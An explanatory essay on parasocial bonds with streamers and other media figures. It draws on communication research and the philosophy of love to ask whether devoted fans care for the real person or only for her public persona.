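# Parasocial attachment: caring for a public persona instead of the person behind it

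## What a parasocial bond is, and what it means to care for someone

A parasocial relationship is a lasting, mostly one-sided bond that an audience member forms with a media figure, such as a newsreader, a singer or a streamer (a person who broadcasts live video, usually from home, while viewers type comments into a chat). Most of these bonds are ordinary. Suppose a man has watched the same streamer four evenings a week for six years. He knows her cat's name and her running jokes, and he can hear when she is tired. He pays a few dollars a month to support the channel, and she once read out a message of his, but she would not recognise him in the street. One evening she tells her viewers that she has not enjoyed streaming for a long time and wants to stop, and the news upsets him for days.

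His distress could be about losing a fixture of his evenings, or about learning that someone he is fond of was unhappy through many of the hours he spent enjoying her company. Research on bonds like his goes back to the 1950s, but *Our Unseen Friend* (Conner, 2015) points out that most of it looks at how the bond affects the audience. Its effect on the person being watched depends partly on what viewers like him want for her.

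### Intimacy at a distance

When television was still new in most homes, the American sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl noticed that viewers responded to a presenter much as they would to an acquaintance, even though the presenter was speaking to a mass audience. Some waited every evening for the newsreader's greeting so that they could return it, as Möri (2024) recounts in *Anytime, anywhere, and with a variety of media characters*. Horton and Wohl (1956), in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*, called this "intimacy at a distance". They called the figure on the screen or at the microphone the "persona", meaning a role that broadcasting had created. Whoever fills the role has to keep up an illusion of closeness with people he cannot see, and has to appear on schedule. The persona's appearance is "a regular and dependable event", and devotees arrange part of their lives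 around it.

Horton and Wohl call the exchange "one-sided, nondialectical, controlled by the performer". The viewer hears the performer but can't reply, so the two never work anything out together. He can switch off, but he can't change the kind of bond they have, as friends often do. He also has none of the obligations of friendship, which AURA Lab's short teaching guide, *Parasocial Interaction*, counts among the attractions. If the streamer's announcement had come from a friend, it would have called for more than disappointment.

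Horton and Wohl did not regard the bond as a disorder, though they knew of extreme cases. *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme in which Jean King talked seductively about her love life, drew marriage proposals from listeners. According to Nicole Liebers and Holger Schramm's history of the field in Forster's *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences* (2023), the two sociologists thought it reasonable for lonely people to look for company in a broadcast and saw a problem only when the persona replaced a social life. The man in the example need not be lonely, though. Later researchers often assumed that devoted viewers were making up for a lack of real company, but the evidence for that is patchy. According to AURA Lab, a 1985 study of local television news viewers by Alan Rubin, Elizabeth Perse and Robert Powell found no correlation between loneliness and its measure of the bond.

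Live streaming strains the idea of a one-way exchange, since the streamer did read his message aloud. Researchers call this the "interactivity problem". *A Systematic Review of Literature on User Behavior in Video Game Live Streaming* describes real two-way exchange between streamers and viewers, though one-way exchange becomes more prominent once the audience passes a certain size. The psychologist David Giles, writing in Forster's handbook, goes further and argues that "social" and "parasocial" are not separate categories, because one bond can contain elements of both. That seems right, and it is why the definition includes the word "mostly". Still, she has talked for six years and he has contributed one message, which is far from a friendship.

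### Two things that go by one name

Parasocial interaction is the feeling, while watching or reading, of being in a real exchange with a media figure. A parasocial relationship is a bond with that figure that continues after the broadcast ends. A man is having a parasocial interaction when a streamer looks into the camera and says goodnight, and he murmurs goodnight back. If he wonders at work days later whether her cold is better, that concern is part of a parasocial relationship. Either can occur without the other. A first-time viewer may feel that a stranger is speaking to him, and a fan may adore an actor who never looks at the camera.

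Horton and Wohl used "para-social relationship" for both the interaction and the lasting relationship, and later researchers confused the terms for decades. Möri illustrates the difference with a sample questionnaire item for each. The item for interaction is "While watching the clip, I had the feeling that X was aware of me", and the item for the relationship is "I think X could be a friend of mine". The most widely used questionnaire, which Rubin, Perse and Powell published in 1985, is called the Parasocial Interaction Scale, but Jayson Dibble and colleagues showed in 2016 that it mostly measures something closer to the relationship. A study with "interaction" in its title may therefore be about the lasting bond.

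Liebers and Schramm count eight empirical studies from the field's first three decades and nearly 70 from 2020 alone. About five in six of the studies up to 2015 dealt only with friendly bonds, not romantic or hostile ones. But a viewer can feel friendly towards someone without wanting good things for her. Neither of the two sample items measures what the viewer wants for X, so a man could agree strongly with both and still be furious that X is taking a holiday.

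### The person and the persona

The person is the living human being, with interests of her own, whether or not an audience knows of them. The persona is her public image, which selection, performance, editing and audience response produce between them. (The word comes from the Latin for a theatrical mask.)

A persona need not be a lie. The folk singer Woody Guthrie, whose case Conner examines, presented a radio show in Los Angeles from 1937 to 1939 and came across as an "Okie", one of the poor farm migrants whom drought and the Depression had driven west. He drawled, told homespun stories and misspelled words for comic effect. But he had grown up in an oil-boom town, in a family that was well off until its fortunes collapsed. He read widely, lived mostly in big cities and did none of the farm labour he sang about. A newspaper editor who took him on wondered whether he was a phony. Conner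 concludes that Guthrie was "mostly genuine by virtue of a little phoniness", because he had known family ruin and travelled among the migrants, and built the persona by selecting and exaggerating those parts of his life.

Audiences also help build a persona, so "controlled by the performer" is a slight overstatement. Performers decide what to present but have much less control over how people interpret it. A philosopher writing in The Philosophers' Magazine recalls publishing a single article for a general readership in 2018, after which a stranger on Reddit described its author, a Jewish agnostic who uses a laptop, as a pipe-smoking Catholic reactionary with a bow tie and a fountain pen.

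The streamer, too, leaves things out. She doesn't mention her rent, her father's illness or that she has dreaded going live for the past year. These facts about the person are not part of the persona, so the man's detailed picture of her lacks what bears most on how her life is going. Philosophers disagree about whether devotion like his is about the woman at all or only about the image.

### Wanting someone's good for her own sake

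To care for someone, in the sense used here, is to want her to fare well for her own sake. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), Harry Frankfurt puts a disinterested concern for the beloved's good at the centre of love, meaning that the lover wants this good for itself. He adds that love is for a particular individual, so no substitute will do, however similar. If a viewer loses his favourite streamer and another with the same humour and schedule would console him completely, then he valued a way of spending his evenings rather than the streamer herself.

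In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), Stephen Darwall defines a person's welfare as what anyone who cares for her ought to want for her, for her sake. A tour manager may sincerely want a singer to recover her voice because forty concerts depend on it. Her recovery is good for her, but he does not want it for her sake, and his wish may well fade if the insurers pay out. Darwall also separates care from respect. Respecting a person means deferring to her decisions because they are hers to make, while caring for her means being concerned with her good, so someone who both respects and cares for a friend can find that the two conflict.

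Neither philosopher's account of caring requires the other person to care back, or even to know about it. People can care in this sense about a trapped miner they have only read about. So a parasocial bond may involve real care despite being one-sided, though a fan's tears are not enough to show that it does.

### Three things a devoted fan may want

The man may want the persona to continue, with the streams, the jokes and the familiar character on Thursday nights. He may want the woman to get what she now wants. And he may want her life to go well. For most of the six years he had no reason to tell these wishes apart, because she liked the work and it suited her. His subscription served all three, and so did the get-well message he sent when she had flu. A fan's conduct in good times is therefore poor evidence of what he cares about, and he may not know himself.

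Her announcement changes this. The table gives four situations she might be in, and the course that each wish favours.

| Her situation | Wanting the persona to continue | Wanting her to get what she now wants | Wanting her to fare well |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys streaming and it suits her | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
| The work is wearing her out and she wants to stop | Carry on | Stop | Stop |
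| The work is making her ill and she insists on continuing | Carry on | Carry on | Stop |
| After one terrible week she wants to quit a life that suits her | Carry on | Stop | Carry on |

Someone who wants the persona to continue will reach the same answer in every row, whatever is happening to the woman, though this wish can favour a short break if the alternative is a collapse that would end the channel for good. The other two wishes depend on the woman herself, one on her decision and the other on her welfare. They usually lead to the same answer, because people are mostly decent judges of their own lives, but in the last two rows they lead to different ones.

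The last row is the awkward case in practice. Someone who cares about her might reasonably tell her not to decide this week. A fan who only wants more streams has a motive to give the same advice, and to believe he is giving it for her sake. Almost everything he knows about which row fits her comes from the streams, where until now she has hidden how she felt.

A persona has no welfare, though people naturally speak of caring for a character. It can become popular, go stale or fall into disgrace, but none of this is good or bad *for the persona* in the way that exhaustion is bad for the person behind it, because an image has no experiences and no life that could go better or worse. "Caring for a persona" can therefore only mean wanting it preserved, so that the show goes on and the character stays recognisable.

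Wanting a persona preserved need not be selfish or silly. Frankfurt allows that people love countries, traditions and ideals, and he counts concern for the existence of what one loves as part of loving it. Some people give years of unpaid work to a dying language, and a fan might be just as selfless, wanting the channel to survive for newcomers even if he never watched it again. But however generous he is, this is a different wish from wanting the woman to fare well. And unlike a language, which can pass to new speakers, this persona, as things stand, exists only as long as she sits down in front of a camera four evenings a week.

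A similar question arises for AI systems. Language models learn what people are like largely from text, which, like a livestream, leaves out a great deal about them. If such a system comes to have some concern for human beings, that concern might be for the people themselves or only for the text's picture of them.

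## How a persona is made and how people bond with it

Viewers can bond only with the persona they see, which several people have usually helped shape. A streamer chooses what to show, with advice from her manager if she has one, and the platform's recommendation software shows the result to some people and not others. Viewers react, and she keeps their reaction in mind the next time she goes live.

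### Many hands

Film stars once reached the public mainly through studios and magazines. Influencers, who build an audience on social media and often make a living from it, publish their own material, much of it about themselves. Li, Liu and Liu (2026) write in *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes* that influencers disclose their circumstances, relationships and feelings more often and in more detail than anyone in earlier mass media. But a viewer who hears so much about a streamer's cat has little reason to suspect that the streamer is leaving anything out, such as her father's illness.

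Disclosure can also be part of a creator's job. *What are parasocial relationships doing to our brains?* (Rosenberg, 2024) reports that creators on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram cultivate parasocial bonds as part of their business model, because followers who feel personally close are loyal customers. *Construct validation and measurement invariance of the Parasocial Relationships in Social Media* (Boyd, Rocconi and Morrow, 2024) presents a questionnaire on bonds with online celebrities and suggests that managers could use it to gauge the bond and design "more engaging and satisfying media content". A manager who took this advice would keep whatever raised the score, but the score would not measure whether the material was true of the client or whether making it was wearing her out.

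This division of labour is easiest to see with virtual streamers, or VTubers. A VTuber is a human performer who appears on screen as an animated character, usually in the style of Japanese anime, with software copying the performer's movements onto the character in real time. In *VTubers as Animated Performances*, Wang uses Nanba Yūki's three-layer scheme. The person is the human performer. The fictional character is the avatar, with its looks and brief backstory. The media persona forms when the performer acts as the character in front of an audience, and it corresponds to "persona" in this report.

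Houshou Marine, for instance, has more than 3.4 million subscribers. Her character is a 17-year-old girl who dreams of becoming a pirate, and her performer is over 30. Her persona is distinct from both, and includes a joke about the difference in their ages. She tells viewers that she is on her "second round of being 17", and has answered their questions as a 78-year-old Marine from a parallel world. The joke depends on viewers knowing something about the performer, so it could not have been part of the avatar's design, and a 30-year-old woman streaming under her own face would have no reason to make it.

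Companies have a large influence on VTubing. *Can't believe I'm crying over an anime girl* (Lee, Wang and Lu, 2025) cites figures showing that independent performers run 73.9% of VTuber channels but attract only 29.4% of viewing hours. But a company cannot fully control a persona after launching it, because the performer and fans also shape it. The Japanese company Cover presented its VTuber AZKi as a virtual diva. She still sings, but Wang recounts that she also turned out to have a gift for GeoGuessr, a game of guessing places on Google Maps, and that she plays a *yandere*, a mentally unstable character type from anime, at her fans' request.

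In *The Drama of Celebrity* (2019), the literary scholar Sharon Marcus argues that stars, media and publics make celebrity together and that none of them controls the outcome. Her main case is the nineteenth-century French actress Sarah Bernhardt. Bernhardt posed for a photograph in a coffin, newspapers caricatured her thinness, and theatregoers made scrapbooks about her, arranged to their own taste. Marcus argues against the view that publicity manufactures stars and the public accepts them uncritically, and she also doubts that stars rise on talent alone.

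Bernhardt could read her reviews the next morning, but a streamer can watch the chat respond while she is still speaking. If the chat speeds up when she tells a story about a disastrous date and slows down when she mentions being tired, she will probably tell more stories about dates and mention tiredness less. She doesn't have to plan this, or even notice it. After a few years, she and her viewers have shaped her persona together.

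In an analysis of 300 VTuber videos that Wang discusses, Manting Chen and Rocco Juanlei Hu found performers deliberately letting their human selves show through the avatar, which Chen and Hu call "virtual breaking". Wang thinks the animation matters more than these glimpses. A cheaper, two-dimensional avatar can do little more than tilt its head and change its expression, so the performer has to convey most feelings by voice, and the performer's tired eyes don't show. A streamer without an avatar can hide less, though make-up, lighting and a cheerful greeting still cover a good deal.

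### What a loyal follower learns from truthful posts

Selection can mislead people even when nobody lies. Suppose 40% of the streamer's days are good, and she posts a short, truthful note at the end of some days. She posts on 90% of the good days and on 20% of the others.

Suppose a creator has 40 good days out of 100 and posts on 36 of them. She makes only 12 posts on the other 60 days. Her followers therefore see 48 posts, 36 of them about good days, so her life looks good 75% of the time when it is actually good 40% of the time.

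Following her more closely makes a follower more certain of the proportion but no more accurate. A month of posts, about 14 of them, gives an estimate with a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points either way. If one day's mood has no bearing on the next, five years of posts, nearly 900, narrow the margin to about 3 points, but the estimate settles around 75% instead of the true 40%.

He may reply that everyone knows people post their highlights, and that he allows for it. The trouble is knowing how much to allow. In terms of odds, the relation is

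odds of a good day among her posts = odds of a good day in her life × (posting rate on good days ÷ posting rate on other days)

Here that is 40/60 × 90/20, or two thirds times 4.5, which gives 3 to 1. To work out how often her days are good, he needs the 4.5, which he can't get from her posts. Another streamer who has good days 75% of the time and posts on 48% of all days, whatever her mood, would publish just as many posts, with the same mix of good and bad. Only one of the two women is doing well, but a follower can't tell which from their posts.

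A follower could learn more from the days a creator doesn't post if he knew how she decided when to post. She doesn't post on 52 days in 100, and only 4 of those 52 are good days. A flatmate who sees her on those days can notice how she is doing.

Managers, platforms and audiences can all add to the distortion. The table follows the same woman through some changes.

| What happens | Good days in her life | Posts on good days | Posts on other days | Good days among the posts people see |
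|---|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses freely when to post | 40% | 90% | 20% | 75% |
| The platform also shows good-day posts to twice as many people | 40% | 90% | 20% | 86% |
| The platform treats all posts alike, but her gloomy posts get little response and she halves them | 40% | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| She keeps the new posting habit and her life gets worse | 25% | 90% | 10% | 75% |

In the last row she has lost more than a third of her good days, but her mix of posts looks the same as it did at the start. Followers can see only that she posts less, which could equally mean she is busy or has a new boyfriend. A follower who sincerely wants her to be happy, and believes she mostly is, sees no reason to do anything.

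The numbers are invented, and the bias can run the other way. Some people post mainly when they are upset, and some audiences reward distress. In either case, followers will think the person's life is worse than it is. The same calculation applies to any record whose contributors choose what goes in, including the text AI systems use to learn about people.

### Being looked at

The oldest explanation for why followers become attached to a performer is that the performer seems to be talking to them. Horton and Wohl's viewers returned the newsreader's greeting. In 2011 the communication researchers Tilo Hartmann and Charlotte Goldhoorn tested the idea in *Horton and Wohl Revisited*. They showed 198 people a television performer, varying whether the performer turned towards the viewers and how directly the performer's words addressed them. Participants then rated statements, including that the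 performer "knew I was there" and "reacted to what I said or did".

Direct address strengthened participants' feeling of being in an exchange, as Horton and Wohl would have expected. Participants who felt this more strongly also enjoyed the clip more and felt more bound by ordinary social manners, even though a recorded performer cannot see how a viewer behaves.

Rosaen, Dibble and Hartmann (2019), in *Does the experience of parasocial interaction enhance persuasiveness*, tested whether the same technique makes messages more persuasive. They showed 465 people three brief health messages and varied whether the presenter's body faced the viewer. Facing the viewer again raised the sense of exchange. It had no significant effect on how persuasive people found the message or on their attitude to the advice, and they felt only marginally more obliged to comply. So a performer can produce the feeling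 fairly easily, but it may not influence viewers much on first acquaintance.

Direct address seems to work differently from drawing a viewer into a character's point of view. *The Differential Effects of Direct Address on Parasocial Experience and Identification* used clips from the political drama *House of Cards*, whose main character interrupts his scheming to confide in the camera. Some viewers saw clips with these asides and others saw clips without them. The results supported a distinction between feeling that one is with a character and identifying with him, which means merging one's own identity with his. A viewer who feels that the politician is confiding in him still sees himself as a separate person.

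Most people feel only a faint sense of exchange. In *Enriching research of parasocial experiences through better measurement of parasocial processing (PSP)*, Möri, Mangold and Fahr (2026) asked two samples of about 500 American adults to rate Hartmann and Goldhoorn's statements while thinking of a media character they had watched. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 1.4 in one sample and 1.5 in the other. The same people averaged 3.0 on a scale about friendship with the character. Some were asked to recall a character they disliked, and characters in dramas seldom look into the camera, so favourite streamers would probably score higher. Still, people evidently do not need to believe that a figure can see them to feel something like friendship.

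### Coming back

The largest synthesis of this research, *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships* (Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier, 2020), pooled 120 studies from four decades. It also finds that parasocial interaction, the momentary feeling, is separate from a parasocial relationship, the lasting bond, and that the two are only moderately correlated. Parasocial relationships better predicted how involved people became with the media in question, but it found no difference between the two for persuasion. Parasocial relationships were strongly correlated with factors that also help friendships develop, such as seeing the other person as similar to oneself, and with identification, absorption in a story and persuasion.

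The link with persuasion is hard to reconcile with the health messages, where a stronger sense of exchange persuaded hardly anyone. There are two possible explanations, and both may be true. People may bond with figures whose views they already share, which would produce the correlation without much persuasion. A few minutes with a stranger may also be a poor test of how much a favourite can persuade people who have followed them for years.

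Boyd and colleagues surveyed 606 adults, average age about 24, about their favourite online celebrity. Three quarters followed that person mainly on YouTube and 18% on Twitch, the main live-streaming site. People who looked at the celebrity's content more often reported more interest in them, more effort to find out about them and a stronger sense of company, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.30. How often they looked had little to do with whether they shared the celebrity's opinions (0.09). The year they started following the celebrity made no detectable difference to any of these.

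On this evidence, someone who has watched every day for four months may be as attached as the man who has watched for six years. But a survey taken at one moment can't show whether watching causes attachment or attached people watch more. And because everyone answered about a favourite, the data include few weak bonds, old or new.

For the questions about knowledge, followers rated whether they searched for information about the celebrity and whether they were aware of "the personal details" of the celebrity's life, but nobody checked whether what they believed was accurate. In the selection example, a follower who had read all 900 posts and wrongly believed that the streamer was happy three days in four could score very high.

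Researchers commonly say that self-disclosure deepens these bonds, as one would expect from how friendships form. Li and colleagues write that unfiltered disclosure, behind-the-scenes access, replies to comments and live streaming all make an influencer seem more available, and that recommendation systems add to this impression by showing people the same face every day. However, they present this as background to their study and did not test it. The effect of disclosure is also hard to separate from the effects of posting and replying, because the influencers who disclose most are often the ones who post and reply most.

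### One and a half sides

Live chat lets a streamer reply to viewers, which television could not do. Rachel Kowert and Emory Daniel call a viewer's bond with a live streamer "one-and-a-half-sided". In Lee and colleagues' summary of the idea, the viewer might get a reply, belongs to a community that watches together, often wants to be like the streamer, feels strongly about what happens, and finds the streamer available much of the time. A page on the University of Florida's *More is Not Necessarily Merrier* similarly describes Twitch as a "masspersonal" medium, which combines the reach of broadcasting with more personal communication.

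A streamer can reply to only a small share of a large audience. Answering two messages a minute for three hours is hard work, and it adds up to 360 answers. That reaches at most 18% of 2,000 viewers, and fewer than 1% of 50,000. The man whose message she read out once in six years got more of her attention than most of her viewers ever will. But everyone watching hears every answer. A viewer who has never typed a word can see that she reads the chat, laughs at it and remembers a regular's exam, and he can suppose that she would do the same for him.

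A streamer's replies do little to correct a viewer's picture of her. If he asks how she is, she answers in front of the whole audience and selects what to share, as she does with everything else she says on air. She learns even less about him. So the chat makes the bond feel more mutual, though neither learns much about how the other's life is going.

Viewers do not seem to need to see a streamer's real face to form a bond. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Jan-Philipp Stein and colleagues in which VTubers and ordinary streamers produced similar levels of parasocial interaction, although viewers could see the VTubers as less human. They also cite a study of gaming streams by Joon Soo Lim and colleagues, who found that viewers with stronger bonds were more likely to keep watching a favourite streamer. Bonds tended to be stronger among viewers who wanted to be like the streamer and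 among those who felt emotionally engaged. When a company retires a VTuber, viewers lose the persona they bonded with, although the performer is usually still alive and well.

### Who forms these bonds, and what they get from them

Lonely people are not especially likely to form parasocial bonds. Tukachinsky and colleagues found no significant relationship between these bonds and social deficiencies, which fits the 1985 result for television news viewers. Gayle Stever, a psychologist who studies fans, told Rosenberg that people who are not lonely are just as likely to form a connection with someone on a screen, and that she had observed healthier parasocial bonds in people with better real-life connections. An average across 120 studies can hide a minority of lonely fans whose main company is a streamer, but it is evidence against assuming that the ordinary fan is socially deprived.

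Fans say that their bonds with personas help meet their emotional needs. Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues (2024), in *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs*, ran three studies with 3,085 people in total. In the first, 1,688 participants each named someone close to them, an acquaintance, a YouTuber they felt they knew well and one they hardly knew. They rated how effective each was at meeting seven emotional needs, such as being cheered up when sad. They rated close friends and family highest, followed by the familiar YouTuber, the acquaintance and the unfamiliar YouTuber.

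The same order appeared in the second study among 501 British and American adults, some of whom answered about film stars or fictional characters. The 501 came from a larger group of 1,087, of whom 52% reported at least one strong parasocial bond. Responsiveness was an exception in both studies. People rated the favourite no more responsive than the acquaintance on items such as whether he or she "sees the 'real' me". People seem to find a favourite YouTuber comforting without believing that the YouTuber understands them.

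In the third study, 896 people wrote about a time when someone close had either hurt or supported them, then rated their favourite YouTuber. Overall, the hurt group did not see the YouTuber as more responsive, although Lotun and colleagues had expected it to. Participants with high self-esteem did show this effect, but it was small, and the researchers had not predicted its direction.

These ratings record what people believe about their YouTubers, and nobody measured whether watching one cheered them up. Recruitment may also have raised the YouTubers' scores. For the first and third studies, the researchers paid ten YouTubers up to £200 each to promote the survey in their videos, so the participants were probably more willing than most viewers to act on a YouTuber's suggestion.

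Evidence on actual well-being is more mixed. Li and colleagues combined 17 studies of bonds with social media figures. Stronger bonds were moderately correlated with both greater well-being (r = 0.42) and more addictive use of social media (r = 0.33). The same person can experience both, loving a channel and being unable to stop watching it. Fourteen of the studies were surveys at a single point in time, so influencers may make people happier, or happy people may warm to influencers more readily.

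The category is also loose. One of the 17 studies concerned the actor Robin Williams, who became famous decades before Instagram existed. Li and colleagues report much stronger associations for parasocial interaction (0.56) than for parasocial relationships (0.22), but one of the studies they class under interaction measured perceived friendship with virtual influencers, which seems more like a relationship. The comparison is probably not very useful until researchers agree on what they are measuring. The studies also measured outcomes for audiences but not for the influencers themselves.

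### Looking for concern in the questionnaires

Researchers have given fans questionnaires for decades, but few of the standard items come close to separating concern for a person from enjoyment of her persona. They therefore have little data on what fans want for the people they follow.

Möri and colleagues reproduce a ten-item version of the Parasocial Interaction Scale. Viewers rate whether they look forward to the next episode, miss the figure between episodes, find the figure attractive and would like to meet. *Connecting Generations in the Digital Age*, a study of older Chinese influencers and their young audiences, describes the scale as often reflecting general liking. One item, "I feel sorry for CHARACTER when he/she makes a mistake" (with the name filled in), concerns how things go for the figure. A viewer may feel sorry for a newsreader who stumbles over a name, but may also wince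 because the mistake spoiled the programme.

Hartmann and Goldhoorn's statements are all about whether the performer notices and reacts to the viewer, so they don't measure concern for the performer. The Multidimensional Measure of Parasocial Relationships is newer and was made for social media. *Brazilian adaptation and validation of the Multidimensional Measure of Parasocial Relationships (MMPR)* (Daniele, Moura and colleagues, 2025) prints all 18 items and reports the results of testing them on 398 Brazilians. The items cover feeling connected, sharing the figure's values, liking and forwarding posts, and taking the figure's advice on what to buy or eat, but none covers whether the follower cares how the figure's life is going. The part about advice and purchases correlated most strongly with the total score (0.86), partly because it supplies six of the 18 items.

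One of the questionnaire's 18 items does address the gap between person and persona. Followers rate the statement that the figure does not portray himself or herself authentically, and agreement is evidently meant to indicate a weaker bond. Yet someone who cared about a streamer might be the first to suspect that her cheerfulness was an act, and that suspicion would lower his attachment score.

Riva Tukachinsky's friendship scale has the most promising wording. One item is "I would promote the well-being of CHARACTER", and others are about giving emotional support and being someone the character can count on. In the version that Möri and colleagues used, these items begin "If CHARACTER was a real person", so they are about an imaginary friendship. They are also scored together with items about trusting the character completely and wishing to ask for advice, which are about what the viewer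 would get. Möri and colleagues' own new inventory includes "I felt compassion for CHARACTER", but groups it with catching the character's moods, even though someone can catch a sad mood from a film and want only to shake it off.

For real people on social media, the survey by Boyd and colleagues comes closest. It includes "I care about what happens to [NAME]" and "I hope [NAME] achieves their goals". Both belong to a group of seven items labelled "Interest In", which also includes "I look forward to seeing [NAME]'s content" and an item about willingness to follow the celebrity's second account. The researchers grouped the items using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding questions that people tend to answer similarly.

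Each item has a loading, a measure of how closely it follows the group's common factor. The loading is 0.75 for caring and 0.81 for looking forward to the content. If the common factor is all that connects the two items, their expected correlation is the product of their loadings, about 0.61. So people who enjoy the content generally say that they care, though far from always. The common factor accounts for about 56% of the variation in answers about caring (0.75 squared). The remaining 44% might include real concern unrelated to enjoyment, or it might be noise, but a total score for interest leaves it out either way.

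The questions are at fault as well as the scoring. Most followers presumably answered in good times, when wanting the show and wanting the person to thrive don't conflict. To separate the two, a questionnaire would need an item in which they do, such as "I would want [NAME] to stop for good if making videos was making them ill". It would also help to include "I would be upset if [NAME] stopped, whatever the reason", because a follower could honestly agree with both.

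## Whom a fan's devotion is about

A follower who says in a survey that he cares what happens to a streamer might mean the woman herself or the cheerful character he watches. Some people would say he loves a fiction, while others would say he loves the woman but has an incomplete and partly false picture of her. If he loves only a fiction, he doesn't care for anyone in the sense used here, because a fictional character has no welfare.

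### Why it might be a fiction

Archer and Robb, in *Ethics of Parasocial Relationships* (2025), think that fans love real people, but they fairly set out the opposing case that fans love a persona. Performers and producers create the sense of closeness on purpose. Horton and Wohl called the broadcasters' manner "designed informality". Directors use close-ups, which make a stranger's face appear as near as a friend's, and chat-show hosts choose clothes and gestures that make them look like people their viewers might know.

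Part of the image may also be false. Paris Hilton, the American heiress and television personality, used a babyish voice in public, then revealed that it was part of a "dumb blonde" act. One might think that anyone fond of the woman with that voice was fond of nobody, because no such woman existed.

The philosophy of love gives a further reason, which would apply even to a completely honest performer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005), the classicist Gregory Vlastos complained that Plato and Aristotle describe love of a person's excellent qualities, not of the person. If a viewer loves only a streamer's warmth, quick wit and low voice, then anyone else with those qualities should do just as well.

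### The case for the real person

Archer and Robb begin with the philosopher Hugh LaFollette's definition of a personal relationship, in which each party relates to the other as a unique individual and not merely as someone who fills a role or meets a need. They contrast a regular at a pub with the friends of its barman, Remco. The regular wants somebody to pour drinks and recommend a beer, and another competent barman would suit him just as well. Remco's friends care about him in particular. They also favour him over strangers, for instance by buying him a birthday present or considering his feelings before they move to another city. Archer and Robb treat this favouring, which philosophers call partiality, as another mark of a personal relationship.

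Devoted fans can care about the person behind the persona. Britney Spears lived for thirteen years under a conservatorship, a legal arrangement that gave other people control of her affairs. Fans, most of whom had never met her, protested against it, offered to carry legal documents to the court for her and called the police to check that she was safe. She released albums and performed for much of that time, so fans who wanted only the show had little reason to object.

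Archer and Robb conclude that most, if not all, parasocial relationships are personal. Their examples come from unusually devoted fans, so they support a narrower claim. Someone who watches whichever cheerful streamer is live is much more like the regular at the pub.

An obvious objection is that the star does not return the fan's feelings. Archer and Robb reply that some stars do respond, since Lady Gaga answers some fans and Taylor Swift has invited some to private concerts. But this reply applies to very few fans, and Archer and Robb themselves cite an analysis of fans' Twitter messages to celebrities in which not one message got an answer. Their better reply follows the philosophers Becky Miller and Pilar Lopez-Cantero in distinguishing love of things that could never love anyone back, such as basketball, from love of a particular person who happens not to return it, which is still love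 of that person.

A man who silently adores a colleague has strong feelings about her, but his unrequited love doesn't put the two of them in a relationship. LaFollette's definition also requires *each* party to treat the other as a unique individual, and a star with a million followers can't do that. Archer and Robb offer unconvinced readers a weaker claim, that parasocial bonds share distinctive forms of the features that make relationships personal. The weaker claim is enough here because the question is whom the fan's feelings are about, which depends only on his side of the bond.

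They answer the point about false images in two ways. First, they say that a star's public self is part of who she is, and that she may come to see herself through it. This is true of some stars, but it doesn't fit well with a performer who hates her image and drops it when she gets home. Their second answer, that ordinary love survives false beliefs, is more persuasive. A woman may love her brother for years without knowing that he gambles, and nobody would say that she had loved a fictional brother who didn't gamble.

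A sister can be wrong about her brother and still love him, which gives good reason to think that a fan who is wrong about a star can still love the real person. It gives much less reason to think that he knows what she is like. A sister's mistakes are usually scattered, and she has many chances to correct them. A fan learns about the star mainly from what she and her team choose to show, so his mistakes may all lean the same way.

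Another objection is that the bond is too lopsided to count as a relationship. Archer and Robb reply that fans and scholars both use the word, so anyone who wants to forbid it should explain why. But this usage doesn't prove much, since people also talk about their relationship with food.

### A particular woman, or whoever fits

Philosophers call an attitude *de re* (Latin for "about the thing") if it is about a particular individual, and *de dicto* ("about what is said") if it is about whoever fits a description. *Evans*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes on the British philosopher Gareth Evans, gives an example. Tom believes that the oldest living European is Norwegian, because he thinks Norwegians live a long time. The oldest living European is actually an Italian called Giuseppe. Tom's belief is *de dicto*, because he has never heard of Giuseppe and has no opinion about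 him.

The same distinction applies to wishes. Someone who hears a jingle on the radio and hopes its composer got paid wishes well to whoever wrote it. If the composer is his sister and he hopes that *she* got paid, his wish is *de re*. Ordinary love seems to be *de re*. In *Love De Re* (1986), Kraut tried to explain how that is possible when people fall in love with one another's qualities.

Grau (2010), in *Love and History*, sets out and defends Kraut's comparison of love with proper names. Philosophers once thought that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's description of its bearer. Saul Kripke showed that people often refer to someone successfully even when their description of that person is false. Someone may believe only that Chubby Checker wrote "The Twist". He didn't, but the speaker is still talking about him, because the name reached the speaker through a chain of speakers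 that goes back to Chubby Checker. Kraut thinks that love also attaches to someone through history. A man's love is for the woman he met and shared experiences with, so it doesn't pass to another woman who has the same qualities, or even to one who has more of them.

On this view, if a similar streamer would fully console a viewer, he never loved the one he lost. A perfect copy is a harder case. Kraut and Grau think a lover may reasonably refuse the swap, but Derek Parfit thought one *ought* to love an exact replica of a woman one loves, since the replica would have her whole mind, including her apparent memories. Parfit's argument doesn't defend a fan who happily switches to a mimic, because the mimic copies the streamer's jokes and catchphrases but not her mind or anything she keeps off the air.

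Kraut's view allows love to end. "Every love has its limits," he writes. Amélie Rorty criticised him for praising a rigid love that ignores change, but Grau shows that she misread "rigid," which in Kripke's technical sense means only that a name always refers to the same bearer. Grau adds that someone who loves a set of qualities has more reason to want them to stay the same, because he loses what he loves when they go. This may partly explain why fans, as Archer and Robb describe, hold a star to an identity she has outgrown.

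Vlastos's worry about qualities also has an answer, which Grau traces to the philosopher Alan Soble. The basis of love is whatever draws the lover in, and its object is the person he loves. The man may have started watching because the streamer was funny, and he may stay for the same reason. Her humour is then a basis of his love, but she is its object. Other emotions work the same way. A child who fears a harmless dog because she thinks it bites is mistaken about the dog, but she still fears that dog. So a persona, even a largely false one, can be the basis of a fan's devotion without being its object.

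### Where the fan's picture came from

If fit doesn't decide whom a fan's devotion is about, the source of the fan's information might. Evans argued that the body of information associated with a name is about its dominant source, the thing whose states and doings have caused most of it. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island. People who say "Madagascar" today are talking about the island because it has caused nearly everything they believe about the place. Evans thought love raised a similar question. A man in love with one of two identical twins may know nothing that is true only of her, but she is the one he has met and looked at.

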